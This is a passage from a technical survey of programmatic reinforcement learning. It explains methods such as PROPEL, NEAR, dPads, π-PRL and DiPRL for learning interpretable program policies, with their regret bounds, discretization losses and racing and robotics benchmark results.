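|---|---|---|---|
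| Best single rule for each problem | 17.71% | 16.57% | 7.74% |
| PPO network choosing among the rules | 16.96% | 16.67% | 7.06% |
| Random DSL-S program | 31.12% | 32.14% | 18.89% |
| DSL-S program after 100 episodes | 13.57% | 11.86% | 4.19% |
| DSL-S program after 10,000 episodes | 9.14% | 7.08% | 1.02% |
| Neural scheduler that samples full schedules | 6.50% | 7.60% | 2.10% |
| Conventional solver (CP-SAT), one hour | 0.02% | 2.80% | 3.90% |

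A random program in the language does much worse than the best single rule, so the language alone doesn't produce good schedules. The PPO network chooses among the same five rules, so the rules don't explain why the program search beats it. A more likely reason is that the only reward comes at the end of the schedule. PPO has to estimate which of many decisions contributed to that reward, while the program search only scores whole schedules.

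Because the set of rules is fixed, a program can pick only a job that one of the five rules would pick at that moment. The neural scheduler in the table has no such restriction, and it beat the programs on 12 of the 16 problem sets in the main comparison. The programs had 10,000 practice episodes on each problem, so these results don't show how well a single program would handle a new problem.

*Scheduling That Speaks* also proves a bound on how much a program of depth d can lose compared with an optimal policy:

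$$\frac{L_V + L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,c^d$$

L_V and L_Q limit how sharply the best achievable return can change between similar situations. The constant c, which is less than 1, is the largest fraction of a group of situations that can remain after one condition splits it. The bound shrinks exponentially with depth, but slowly when there are five inputs. If each condition halves the range of one input, it takes five levels to halve them all, so c is about 0.87. At a depth of four, the maximum in the experiments, c⁴ is still about 0.57. The bound is relative to the best policy that sees the same five numbers and uses the same five rules, so it doesn't cover what the language leaves out.

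### Letting the system extend its own language

A system can also add functions to its language by itself. In the well-known method introduced by *DreamCoder* (2020), the system solves a batch of tasks, looks for code that recurs in the solutions, and adds it to the language as new functions. It also trains a network to guide the next round of search. Both the new functions and the network contributed substantially to its performance.

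A library of functions can shrink the search. Suppose that the best program in the five-action language is four levels deep, and its bottom two levels always consist of the same subprogram. If the language has a name for that subprogram, it becomes a sixth action, and the best program is only two levels deep. The search then has 172,986 programs to check instead of about 6 × 10²¹. But adding a useless function enlarges the search, roughly doubling the number of programs at depth two and quadrupling it at depth three.

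In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) applied DreamCoder to policies. They recorded trained networks in a maze and in small versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders, then searched for programs that exactly reproduced short stretches of play. They started with stretches of three actions and moved on to longer ones whenever the programs matched at least 10% of the recordings. In the maze, DreamCoder built a library of 17 functions, one of which used seven earlier ones. The library shortened a program that matched 24 steps of play from 13 lines to one.

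Eberhardinger and colleagues also had a language model, CodeT5, write the programs with and without a library. The library helped in the maze but hurt in both Atari games. In Space Invaders, the model used library functions even where the original functions would have been simpler, which made its programs too complicated. None of the methods matched more than about 50 steps, while full episodes can last up to 1,000. The programs therefore explain only pieces of a network's behavior and could not replace the network.

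A library can also guide the search without changing what the language can express. Moraes and Lelis (2024), in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, built such a library to avoid testing edits that leave a program's behavior unchanged. They collected pieces of code from a search on one map of the strategy game MicroRTS, ran each piece on a set of recorded game situations, and kept it only if no other piece produced the same actions in all of them.

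On six other maps, the search usually replaced part of a program with a piece from this library, but sometimes used random code so that it could still reach any program. The same hill-climbing procedure produced much stronger policies with the library than with random code alone. The library policies also compared favorably with the winners of the last three MicroRTS competitions. This supports reusing code between related tasks, although all the maps came from one game and shared one language.

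### Changing the language but not the search

Few experiments vary the language while keeping the search the same, and most of those only add or remove a part. Two examples are the test of CodeT5 with and without a library and the racing experiment without a sketch. In a third, Gumin and colleagues used a coding agent that writes the outline of a program and leaves a gap for exhaustive search to fill. In the full version, the agent could ban forms that made no sense in that gap. When it couldn't, scores fell in 8 of the 14 games and stayed the same in the other 6. Bans can only remove programs, so they must have raised scores by making the search easier.

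*Programmatic Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Mariño, Moraes and colleagues, 2021) describes software that simplifies the language before the search begins. The whole system produced strategies competitive with those of four professional programmers, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller language. None of these studies tests one search method with two complete, independently designed languages on the same tasks, which would be the most direct way to measure the benefits and drawbacks of a richer language.

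## Can the neural teacher be kept close to what a program can express?

NDPS trains its neural oracle without regard to the sketch and then leaves it unchanged. This can result in a large distillation gap, because the program closest to the network may not be the best program in the language.

A task with only two situations shows how much this can cost. The policy outputs one number in each situation, so a whole policy is a pair (a₁, a₂). Suppose its cost, which is the negative of its return, is

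$$C(a_1, a_2) = (a_1 - 1)^2 + 9\,(a_2 - 3)^2$$

An error in the second situation carries nine times the penalty of an equal error in the first. A network can output (1, 3), which has a penalty of 0. Suppose the language has no conditionals, so a program must output the same number in both situations. The program closest to the network outputs (2, 2), for a penalty of 10, but the best program outputs (2.8, 2.8), for a penalty of 3.6. Collecting more examples of the network's behavior would not help, because the closest program would still output (2, 2).

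Garrido-Merchán gives a general limit on such losses. If the program disagrees with the network in a fraction p of situations, weighted by the time the network spends in them, its return is at most 2Rp/(1 − γ)² lower than the network's, where R is the largest possible reward or penalty at one step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, all returns lie between −100 and 100, so a disagreement rate of 1% allows a loss of 200, the entire range. The limit is informative only if the program imitates the network much more closely, which may not be possible in a small language.

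Verma, Le and colleagues designed their 2019 method, PROPEL, to keep the teacher near the program. It starts with a program, trains a network to correct the program's actions, then looks for a new program that imitates the corrected behavior. They first posted the method in July 2019 as *Imitation-Projected Policy Gradient for Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, or IPPG.

### Correct the program, then imitate the result

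In outline, PROPEL works as follows:

```
π = a starting program
repeat T times
    f = a new neural network
    hold π fixed and train f so that π + λf earns more
    h = π + λf
    π = a program that imitates h
output π
```

The combined policy h adds the program's action to the output of the network f multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1 that limits the size of the correction. If the program steers by 0.10, the network outputs 0.60 and λ is 0.2, the car steers by 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.22. The policy h is the teacher for that round, and it differs from a program only by λf.

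Training f requires no gradient through the program, because the program stays fixed and acts as part of the environment. Verma and colleagues used DDPG for this step. They usually made many small gradient updates before returning to a program.

The projection step returns to a program by finding one that imitates h. It works like DAgger, with h as the expert and a program synthesizer, such as the search in NDPS, fitting programs to h's actions. PROPEL can also keep situations recorded in earlier rounds and relabel them with the current teacher's actions, which reduces the amount of simulated driving needed.

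Verma and colleagues tested programs written in a language of switched PID controllers, like the one in NDPS, and regression trees, which apply a series of threshold tests and end in a fixed number for each action. With either kind of program, a method with a fixed teacher amounts to running only the first projection and skipping the loop.

One acceleration program that PROPEL found has the same architecture as the NDPS program for Aalborg and differs only in its parameters. Its targets for engine speed are 0.45 and 0.39 instead of 0.44 and 0.40, and its central band is 11 times as wide. On a track 10 meters wide, this band extends 5.5 centimeters to each side of the center line.

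### Mirror descent

The theory behind PROPEL comes from mirror descent, a method for minimizing a function when only some solutions are allowed. Its simplest form builds on gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that decreases the function fastest. If a step leads to a point that isn't allowed, the method moves to the nearest allowed point.

In the two-situation task, the allowed points are the programs, where a₁ = a₂. The slope of the cost at (2, 2) is (2, −18). With a step size η of 0.05, the gradient step leads to (2 − 0.1, 2 + 0.9) = (1.9, 2.9). The nearest program outputs the average of these numbers, 2.4. Repeating the procedure gives:

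| Round | Program | After the gradient step | Nearest program | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1.9, 2.9) | (2.4, 2.4) | 5.2 |
| 2 | (2.4, 2.4) | (2.26, 2.94) | (2.6, 2.6) | 4.0 |
| 3 | (2.6, 2.6) | (2.44, 2.96) | (2.7, 2.7) | 3.7 |

Each round halves the distance to the best program, (2.8, 2.8). The gradient is steeper in the second situation, where errors matter more, so the teacher changes mainly there. Imitating (1, 3) directly loses the information about how much each situation matters. The correction has to stay small, because if training continued until the teacher reached (1, 3), the projection would give (2, 2) again.

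Mirror descent in general allows other measures of distance. It takes a smooth, strongly convex function ψ and defines

$$D(u, v) = \psi(u) - \psi(v) - \langle \nabla\psi(v),\, u - v \rangle$$

D(u, v) is the amount by which ψ(u) exceeds a straight-line prediction made from v. The gradient step from π to h satisfies ∇ψ(h) = ∇ψ(π) − η∇C(π), and the projection finds the allowed point with the smallest D from h. If ψ(u) is half the squared length of u, then D is half the squared distance, which gives the method in the table. Verma and colleagues mainly use this version.

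In PROPEL, a point is a whole policy, meaning a function that assigns an action to every situation. The steps correspond as follows:

| Mirror descent | PROPEL |
|---|---|
| Start at an allowed point | Start with a program π |
| Estimate the slope of the cost there | Drive in the simulator and record rewards |
| Take a step that may leave the allowed set | Train f to obtain h = π + λf |
| Move to the nearest allowed point | Fit a program that imitates h |

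PROPEL doesn't follow mirror descent exactly, because it uses only the gradient for the network, while strict mirror descent would use the gradient over all combinations of programs and networks.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Regret is the extra cost of the programs an algorithm produces, compared with the best program in the language. Verma and colleagues prove that, on average over T rounds,

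$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi_t)\right] - C(\pi^*) = O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta\right)$$

Here π_t is the program after round t, π* is the best program, and C is the expected cost. The algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited number of noisy simulations. The variance of the estimate is at most σ², and its bias, the error that remains after averaging over the noise, is at most β. The projection error ε is the largest distance between the program the synthesizer returns and the program truly closest to the teacher. The O notation leaves out constant factors.

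Unlike the ε in DAgger's bound, this ε excludes error from expert behavior that the learner cannot represent. It is zero if the synthesizer finds the program closest to the teacher, even when that program is far from the teacher. The bound is relative to the best program, so it doesn't cover the return lost because the language is too small.

The proof tracks the distance from the current program to π*. Each round starts where the previous one ended, so most of these distances cancel when the rounds are added up. An imperfect projection adds at most a fixed amount per round. Over T rounds, the total is proportional to Tε, and dividing by T to get the average leaves ε. Apart from constant factors, the result is

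$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \frac{\epsilon}{\eta} + \eta\,(\sigma^2 + G^2) + \beta$$

where G is the steepest slope of the cost. A large step size η amplifies the noise. With a small one, each round makes little progress, and the projection error can undo much of it. Verma and colleagues balance the two by setting η to √(1/T + ε)/σ, which gives the shorter formula if G isn't large compared with σ.

Projection errors therefore don't accumulate, but they limit how low the bound can go. Suppose that σ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the constants. The bound is about 0.14 after 100 rounds and 0.10 after 10,000, and more rounds hardly lower it. Because of the square root, a projection error of 0.01 can lead to a regret of 0.1. The plots for the racing experiments cover five rounds, after which the bound is about 0.45 even with no projection error.

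The bound also applies to the average of all the programs, while PROPEL outputs the last one. At least one program must be as good as the average, but the last one might not be.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The proof assumes that the cost is convex, meaning that the cost of an average of two policies is never higher than the average of their costs. This can easily fail in driving. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, averaging their steering sends the car into the obstacle. Verma acknowledges that convexity often can't be verified and that the guarantees can fail without it, but expects it to hold for most tasks and reasonably expressive languages. The obstacle example casts doubt on this expectation because such situations are ordinary in driving.

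The set of programs must be convex too, but the average of two short programs may not be a short program. Verma and colleagues propose allowing random mixtures, in which the agent picks one of several programs according to fixed probabilities. A mixture of the two obstacle policies is safe if the agent picks one and follows it throughout. However, PROPEL adds actions in π + λf, which is a different operation from picking between programs, and it outputs a single program instead of a mixture.

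A further assumption is that neural policies are dense in the joint space, meaning that some network comes as close as desired to any sum of a program and a network. This is plausible because networks of unlimited size can approximate a very wide range of functions, but Verma notes that a real network has a fixed width and depth, so the assumption may fail. Such a failure is probably less serious in practice than the lack of convexity, since a large network can closely approximate a short program everywhere except near the thresholds where the program switches branches.

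The cost must also change smoothly with the policy, but a tiny change in steering can decide whether the car crashes.

Verma and colleagues give another bound that estimates the errors from the number of simulated drives. It also assumes that the number of actions is finite, that the agent explores by choosing among them at random, and that programs are differentiable in their parameters. But TORCS has continuous actions, and programs with conditions can change their output abruptly. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper questioned whether differentiability is a safe assumption. Even under these assumptions, σ can grow exponentially with the length of an episode in the worst case.

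The analysis of λ has a gap of its own. For the version that trains only the network, Verma and colleagues give the bound

$$O\left(\lambda\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \lambda^2 L^2\right)$$

where L limits how quickly the slope of the cost can change. A smaller λ reduces both terms, so the formula seems to favor λ = 0, at which the network has no influence and nothing improves. The derivation contains another term, proportional to G²√(1/T + ε)/(λσ), which grows as λ shrinks. The short formula omits it. With that term included, neither a very small nor a very large correction is best.

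An experiment in Verma's thesis is consistent with this. In TORCS, each driving action was a weighted average of the outputs of a fixed program and a neural network. Intermediate weights worked well, but the best results came from a rule that automatically gave the program more weight when the network was uncertain. The combined driver beat both the fixed program and a DDPG network, and its results varied less between training runs than the network's did. The experiment tested the combined policy before any projection into a program.

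### Results on five race tracks

The crash rates given earlier for NDPS come from the main PROPEL experiment, which used 25 random seeds on each of five TORCS tracks. Every policy drove a three-lap race, and Verma and colleagues recorded its best lap time. They counted a crash before the end of a lap as an infinite lap time and took the median over the seeds. The DDPG networks trained for 600 episodes per track.

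The table gives median lap times in seconds, with crash rates in parentheses. "None" means that more than half the runs crashed. NDPS and VIPER are the methods with a fixed teacher. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, distills a network into a decision tree. PROPEL started from a slow, handwritten PID controller, except in the two rows marked "from DDPG," where its first program imitated a trained network.

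| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 (0%) | 322.59 (0%) | 244.19 (0%) | 340.29 (0%) | 402.89 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 78.82 (24%) | 89.71 (28%) | 101.06 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108.25 (24%) | 126.80 (28%) | 163.25 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 83.60 (24%) | 87.53 (28%) | 110.57 (40%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
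| PROPEL program | 93.67 (4%) | 119.17 (4%) | 147.28 (12%) | 124.58 (16%) | 256.59 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78.33 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) | 109.83 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) | 236.01 (36%) |
| PROPEL program, from DDPG | 97.76 (12%) | 108.06 (8%) | 140.48 (48%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |
| PROPEL tree, from DDPG | 78.47 (16%) | 85.46 (4%) | None (56%) | None (68%) | None (92%) |

PROPEL's programs were 6% to 13% faster than those from NDPS on the three tracks where both have a median time, and they crashed much less often. On Ruudskogen, PROPEL's median lap took 124.58 seconds and 16% of its runs crashed, compared with 68% for NDPS and its DDPG teachers. The programs also finished laps on some tracks they had not trained on. They were still 19% to 46% slower than the networks on the three easier tracks, so the loop did not remove the distillation gap.

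Regression trees came closer to the networks' speed. PROPEL's trees were faster than the networks on E-Road, about equal on G-Track and slower on Aalborg. They beat VIPER's trees on Aalborg by only 0.74 seconds, less than the one-second difference treated as negligible in the 2018 experiments. On the two hardest tracks, PROPEL's trees were faster than its PID programs but crashed more often.

### The value of a hand-written start

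PROPEL had both a new training loop and a hand-written starting controller that could already finish every track, so comparing it with NDPS mixes the effects of the two changes. The runs that started from DDPG instead help separate them. In those runs, PROPEL's programs were 10% to 15% faster than NDPS programs on the first three tracks, so the loop improved speed without the hand-written controller. Crash rates fell from 24% to 12% on G-Track and from 28% to 8% on E-Road.

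On Aalborg, however, the crash rate rose from 40% to 48%. On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, it matched the original networks' rates of 68% and 92%. The much lower crash rates on these tracks therefore depended on starting from the hand-written controller. That controller never crashed, so PROPEL gained speed but lost some reliability. On Ruudskogen, for instance, it cut the lap time by 63%, but 4 of the 25 runs crashed.

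When crash rates differ, a gap in median time doesn't show how the typical finishing programs compare. In the DDPG-started runs on Aalborg, 12 of the 25 programs crashed, so the median of 140.48 seconds is the slowest time among the 13 that finished. In the hand-started runs, only 3 crashed, so the median of 147.28 seconds is near the middle of the 22 finishing times.

Two simpler tasks show the distillation gap more clearly, because networks learned both reliably. One is MountainCar with continuous actions, and the other is Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The scores are averages over 25 seeds, and higher is better.

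| Policy | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 0.59 | −875.53 |
| DDPG network | 97.16 | −132.70 |
| NDPS program | 66.98 | −435.71 |
| PROPEL program | 95.63 | −187.71 |
| PROPEL tree | 96.56 | −139.09 |

The gap between the network and the program shrank from 30.18 to 1.53 points on MountainCar and from 303.01 to 55.01 on Pendulum. The starting controllers were very poor, so nearly all of the improvement on these tasks came from the loop. A good start matters more in TORCS, where DDPG often fails to learn. PPO and a related method, trust region policy optimization, could not learn to complete any of the five tracks.

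### Why the racing times changed between papers

The 2018 NDPS time on Aalborg, 2:38.87, is an average lap, while the 2019 time, 2:43.25, is a median of best laps. Using the best lap lowers the time, and counting crashes as infinitely slow raises it.

The setup also changed. The 2019 networks were limited to 600 training episodes, and their policies controlled the brake as well as steering and acceleration. The DDPG network's time on Aalborg fell from 109.66 to 101.06 seconds. No experiment isolates the effect of each change, so the extra four seconds do not show that NDPS got worse.

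The July 2019 preprint by Verma and colleagues lists 158.87 seconds for NDPS on Aalborg, the same figure as in 2018, though it describes its times as best laps. It does not give the number of seeds, which a NeurIPS reviewer asked for. The final paper's larger test, with 25 seeds, reversed at least one comparison. PROPEL's tree beat the network on Aalborg in the preprint, with 99.96 seconds against 104.01, but the network was faster in the final paper, with 101.06 seconds against 109.83.

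Reviewers also objected that the evaluation was too narrow, and one argued that a single complex environment could not show when online imitation would work elsewhere.

### Preparing a teacher for its student

Some later methods, including Garrido-Merchán's rule lists in 2026, still distill programs from a fixed teacher. Recent research on language models has studied a related problem in which the teacher and student are both neural networks. The student writes its own answers during training and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word).

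*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) describes a way to adapt the teacher before this process begins. The student starts to solve a problem, the teacher continues from the student's partial reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards the teacher when the final answer is correct. This trains the teacher on situations the student reaches, including ones that follow from the student's mistakes. The teacher then stays fixed, whereas PROPEL trains a new correction in every round. The method also does not limit how far the teacher's continuation may differ from what the student could write.

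*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares different teachers on programming and mathematics problems. Measured by the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the student's tokens, one teacher differed from the student on average about a sixth as much as two other teachers did. With another student, the same teacher was barely closer than the other two. Closeness therefore depends on both the teacher and the student, so a teacher that suits one student may not suit another. PROPEL avoids this problem by building each teacher from the program it is about to replace.

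## Can gradient descent choose a program's structure?

PROPEL trains its network by gradient descent but finds each program by discrete search. Gradient descent cannot work on a program's structure directly because that structure is discrete. A neural relaxation avoids this problem by replacing a program, or its unfinished parts, with something continuous. The hard part is converting the continuous version back into an ordinary program.

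### A network in place of missing code

*Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) uses neural networks as temporary stand-ins for the unwritten parts of a program. Its method, NEAR, starts from an empty program and applies one grammar rule at a time. Each rule carries a penalty, and NEAR searches for the complete program with the lowest sum of rule penalties and prediction error.

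A half-written program such as "if B then C else ?" makes no predictions, so it has no error to measure. NEAR puts a neural network where the question mark is and trains the whole combination by gradient descent. The remaining error, h, estimates how much finishing the program will add to its cost. With g as the cost of the rules applied so far, each partial program u gets the score

$$f(u) = g(u) + h(u)$$

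The search algorithm A* always extends the partial program with the lowest score. Suppose one partial program has g = 0.10 and h = 0.15, for a score of 0.25, and another has g = 0.20 and h = 0.30, for a score of 0.50. A* extends the first. If this leads to a complete program with a total cost of 0.40, the search can stop without extending the second.

Stopping early is safe only if h does not overestimate the true remaining cost, J. A heuristic with this property is called admissible. A large enough network can imitate any code that might fill the gap to within some small error ε, and it adds no rule costs, so h(u) ≤ J(u) + ε. When A* stops at a program G that isn't the best one, some partial program u on the way to the best one is still waiting, with a score at least as high as G's cost. Writing C* for the lowest possible cost,

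$$\text{cost}(G) \le g(u) + h(u) \le g(u) + J(u) + \epsilon = C^* + \epsilon$$

The result is therefore within ε of the best program. The guarantee depends on training each network almost perfectly, which gradient descent doesn't ensure. Shah and colleagues also combined h with branch-and-bound, which discards any partial program whose score exceeds that of the best complete program found so far.

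The NEAR experiments used supervised learning, where the data include the right answers. The programs labeled recordings of mice, fruit flies and basketball players. One program labels a mouse as sniffing another if the two are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 89% for a recurrent neural network. On the basketball data, the A* version of NEAR reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, with a maximum of 1) of 0.918. The best of four searches without neural guidance reached 0.857, and the recurrent network reached 0.950.

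Shah and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. Applying the method to it would take a lot of computation, because each value of h would require a separate training run in the simulator.

### Mixing every rule in the grammar

In 2021, Cui and Zhu, in *Differentiable Synthesis of Program Architectures*, avoided these separate runs by training all the candidate programs together. Wherever the grammar offers a choice of rules, their system, dPads, computes every option and takes a weighted average of the results. The weights come from the softmax function, which turns any set of scores w into positive numbers that add up to 1:

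$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

Two rules with scores of 2.2 and 0 get weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can shift weight from one rule to another while it fits the programs' parameters. The idea comes from DARTS, a method for designing neural networks automatically.

The mixture grows exponentially with depth. To limit this growth, dPads shares subprograms between different positions and expands the mixture two levels at a time, keeping only the two highest-weighted options at each choice. It then runs an A* search over the remaining options, because shared parts adapt to one another during training and the weights can be misleading.

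An experiment that kept only the top-ranked option at each choice shows how misleading the rankings can be. The F1 score dropped from 0.458 to 0.272 on the mouse data and from 0.945 to 0.808 on the basketball data. Some of that loss may come from the earlier rounds, which also kept only one option.

The full version of dPads found the same basketball architecture as NEAR's A* search in 175 minutes instead of 553. It was slower than A* on the fly dataset, taking 348 minutes against 244, but had a higher F1 score, 0.887 against 0.828. Like NEAR, dPads was tested mainly on supervised sequence tasks.

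### Learning the mixture from reward

Qiu and Zhu applied the same idea to policies in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles* (2022). Their method, π-PRL, needs no neural oracle. Its programs have the form "if B then C else E", like the 2026 CartPole program, but C is a controller instead of a single action.

Two parts of the program have to become continuous. One is the choice of branch. An ordinary conditional switches abruptly when the sum x in its test crosses zero, so π-PRL blends the branches using the sigmoid function:

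$$\sigma(x)\,C + (1 - \sigma(x))\,E, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

In the earlier CartPole example, where the pole leaned slightly to the right, the sum was −0.49. The ordinary program always pushes right then. A sigmoid would instead give "left" a weight of 0.38 and "right" a weight of 0.62.

The other part is the choice of grammar rules, which π-PRL mixes with softmax weights as dPads does. Training then proceeds as follows:

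```
build a mixture of all programs up to a maximum depth
repeat
    hold the rule weights w fixed and improve the parameters θ
    hold the parameters θ fixed and improve the rule weights w
until the return stops rising
keep the rule with the largest weight at each choice, from the top down
train the parameters of the resulting program further
```

Both updates use trust region policy optimization, which looks for the new policy that maximizes

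$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{new}})\right] \le \delta$$

A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in situation s, measured here against the old policy. The objective rises when the new policy makes advantageous actions more likely. D_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and Qiu and Zhu limit it to 0.01. The limit is needed because the data were collected with the old policy and provide little information about a very different one.

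Running the mixture once takes O((km)^d) operations, where k is the number of grammar rules, m is the largest number of unfinished parts that a rule can introduce, and d is the maximum depth. Up to k rules can apply to each unfinished part, and each rule can introduce up to m new ones, so each level multiplies the work by at most km. This language has four rules if there is one for tests, one for controllers and two for programs. The conditional introduces three unfinished parts, so km is 12 and the bound at depth six is 12⁶, or about three million.

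The actual amount of computation is far lower, because only the "else" part can contain another conditional and the candidates share their calculations. For the four-legged Ant robot, the mixture took 2.3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.9 for a single program of depth six.

This grammar also leaves little structure to choose. Every program is a chain of conditionals, so its length determines its architecture, and a maximum depth of six allows at most six architectures. The parameters of each test determine which inputs it uses. Finding the length and retraining the resulting program took between half and twice as many simulated steps as training one program of the right length from scratch. Training a program of each length separately would take more computation but would still be feasible.

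π-PRL's programs often performed much better than programs distilled from a neural network. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot runs as fast as it can, π-PRL's program scored 10,773. The distilled program scored 3,569 and the network 14,627. In a walking task, π-PRL's program scored 5,178 and the network 4,752. Qiu and Zhu also tried their own implementation of PROPEL and found no significant improvement over NDPS.

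### What is lost in discretization

Qiu and Zhu reported that their extracted programs recovered the mixture's performance, but those programs still had sigmoid branches, so an "if" could run both sides at once. In May 2026, Hu and colleagues tested π-PRL with ordinary conditionals and compared it with their own method, DiPRL. The table shows average rewards over three random seeds.

| Policy | HalfCheetah Hurdle | Ant CrossMaze | DoorKey |
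|---|---|---|---|
| π-PRL mixture | 250 | 363 | 0.63 |
| Program extracted from it | −849 | −506 | 0.32 |
| The same program after retraining | −444 | −224 | 0.66 |
| DiPRL program | 724 | 220 | 0.95 |

In HalfCheetah Hurdle, the robot must jump over three hurdles, and in Ant CrossMaze, a four-legged robot walks to one of three goals. This DoorKey is a grid navigation task with a key and a locked door, and is a different version from the Karel task described earlier.

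Extraction lowered the reward on all three tasks. Retraining made up for the drop only on DoorKey, where the results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

Researchers who automate neural network design had already run into this problem. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) reports that a DARTS mixture classified 87.87% of images correctly, but only 10.34% after discretization, which is about what random guessing would get with ten classes. Each part of the mixture had learned to work with blended inputs from the other parts, and discretization took those inputs away.

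The same thing can happen with programs. Suppose program A, with a weight of 0.9, outputs 1, and program B, with a weight of 0.1, outputs −4. The mixture outputs 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Deleting B leaves only A, which outputs 1, so removing a tenth of the weight doubles the output.

Hu and colleagues give a formula for the change in return, J, when one program replaces the mixture:

$$J(\text{program}) - J(\text{mixture}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[m\,(Q_{\text{keep}} - Q_{\text{del}})\right]$$

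Here m is the total weight of the deleted programs. Q_keep and Q_del are the expected returns when the kept and deleted programs, respectively, choose the next action and the mixture chooses every action after that. The average is over the situations that the extracted program reaches. The loss is large if the deleted programs had a lot of weight and chose better actions than the kept ones.

### An entropy penalty on the architecture

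DiPRL reduces m during training, so that little is left to delete at the end. It uses the same mixture as π-PRL but adds a penalty on the entropy of the architecture weights,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where p_i is the weight of candidate i. The entropy is zero when one candidate has all the weight. With six candidates, its maximum is log 6, or about 1.79, when all the weights are equal. DiPRL maximizes the return minus α(H − H̄), where H̄ is a target set to a tenth of the maximum. The coefficient α rises automatically while the entropy is above the target and falls when it is below.

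Low entropy guarantees a small m. Let p_max be the largest weight, so that m = 1 − p_max. Since −log p_i is at least −log p_max for every candidate, the average of these values is too:

$$H = \sum_i p_i\,(-\log p_i) \ge -\log p_{\max}$$

It follows that p_max ≥ e^(−H). Because e^(−H) is never less than 1 − H,

$$m = 1 - p_{\max} \le 1 - e^{-H} \le H$$

For the two programs with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325. The first bound gives m ≤ 0.28 and the second m ≤ 0.325, while the true value is 0.1. The bounds are loose here, but they approach zero as the entropy does.

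If Q_keep and Q_del never differ by more than Δ, the return changes by at most HΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and the entropy H at its target of 0.18, this bound is 18Δ, which guarantees little. In practice, the entropy ended far below the target, at 2.4% of the maximum on Ant CrossMaze and at most 0.4% on the other eight tasks. The entropy on Ant CrossMaze limits the deleted weight there to about 4%.

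*Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* had already used an entropy penalty for neural networks. But according to *The devil is in discretization discrepancy* (2024), the penalty can make entropy drop suddenly, so training settles on a poor design before exploring enough. Increasing the penalty gradually helped, except when the penalty was very strong.

Hu and colleagues found a similar conflict on DoorKey. The average score was 0.95 with the standard entropy target, 0.61 with a target of zero, and 0.19 with a target equal to the maximum entropy. Discretization lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.13 when α was fixed at 0.01, but only from 0.92 to 0.91 when α was fixed at 0.5, a setting that did poorly on LunarLander. With α set automatically, the score was 0.95 before and after. These comparisons are the best evidence for the penalty because they vary it within a single method. But they are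 noisy, since a weaker penalty, with α fixed at 0.001, did better on DoorKey than 0.01, scoring 0.94 before discretization and 0.70 after.

### The bound does not cover hard thresholds

Turning the mixture into an ordinary program requires removing all but one candidate and replacing each sigmoid with a hard threshold that picks one branch. The bound covers only the removal, because the proof keeps the sigmoid branches in the remaining program. Even at zero entropy, the bound doesn't account for the effect of replacing those sigmoids with hard thresholds.

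CartPole shows why the two changes are independent. Multiplying all five numbers in the program's test by ten doesn't affect the ordinary program, because the sum keeps its sign. But in the example above, it reduces the sigmoid's weight for "left" from 0.38 to less than 0.01. The unscaled program therefore changes much more when its threshold becomes hard, even though both versions have the same architecture and zero architecture entropy.

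Replacing sigmoids with hard thresholds probably explains the drop on HalfCheetah Hurdle. Before extraction, π-PRL's entropy there was only 0.4% of the maximum, which limits the deleted weight to about 0.7%, yet the average reward fell from 250 to −849. Hu and colleagues also point to the thresholds. The 2022 results support this explanation, because π-PRL's programs kept their sigmoids in those experiments and needed essentially no retraining on the same task.

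The entropy penalty therefore doesn't explain why DiPRL reached 724 on HalfCheetah Hurdle. Part of the difference may come from training time. π-PRL used half of its training budget on the mixture and the other half on retraining the extracted program, while DiPRL used the whole budget on one continuous run.

Another solution is to use hard thresholds from the start. The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists training on discretized designs throughout the search as one way to reduce the loss from discretization. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with decision trees in which each test compares one input with a threshold.

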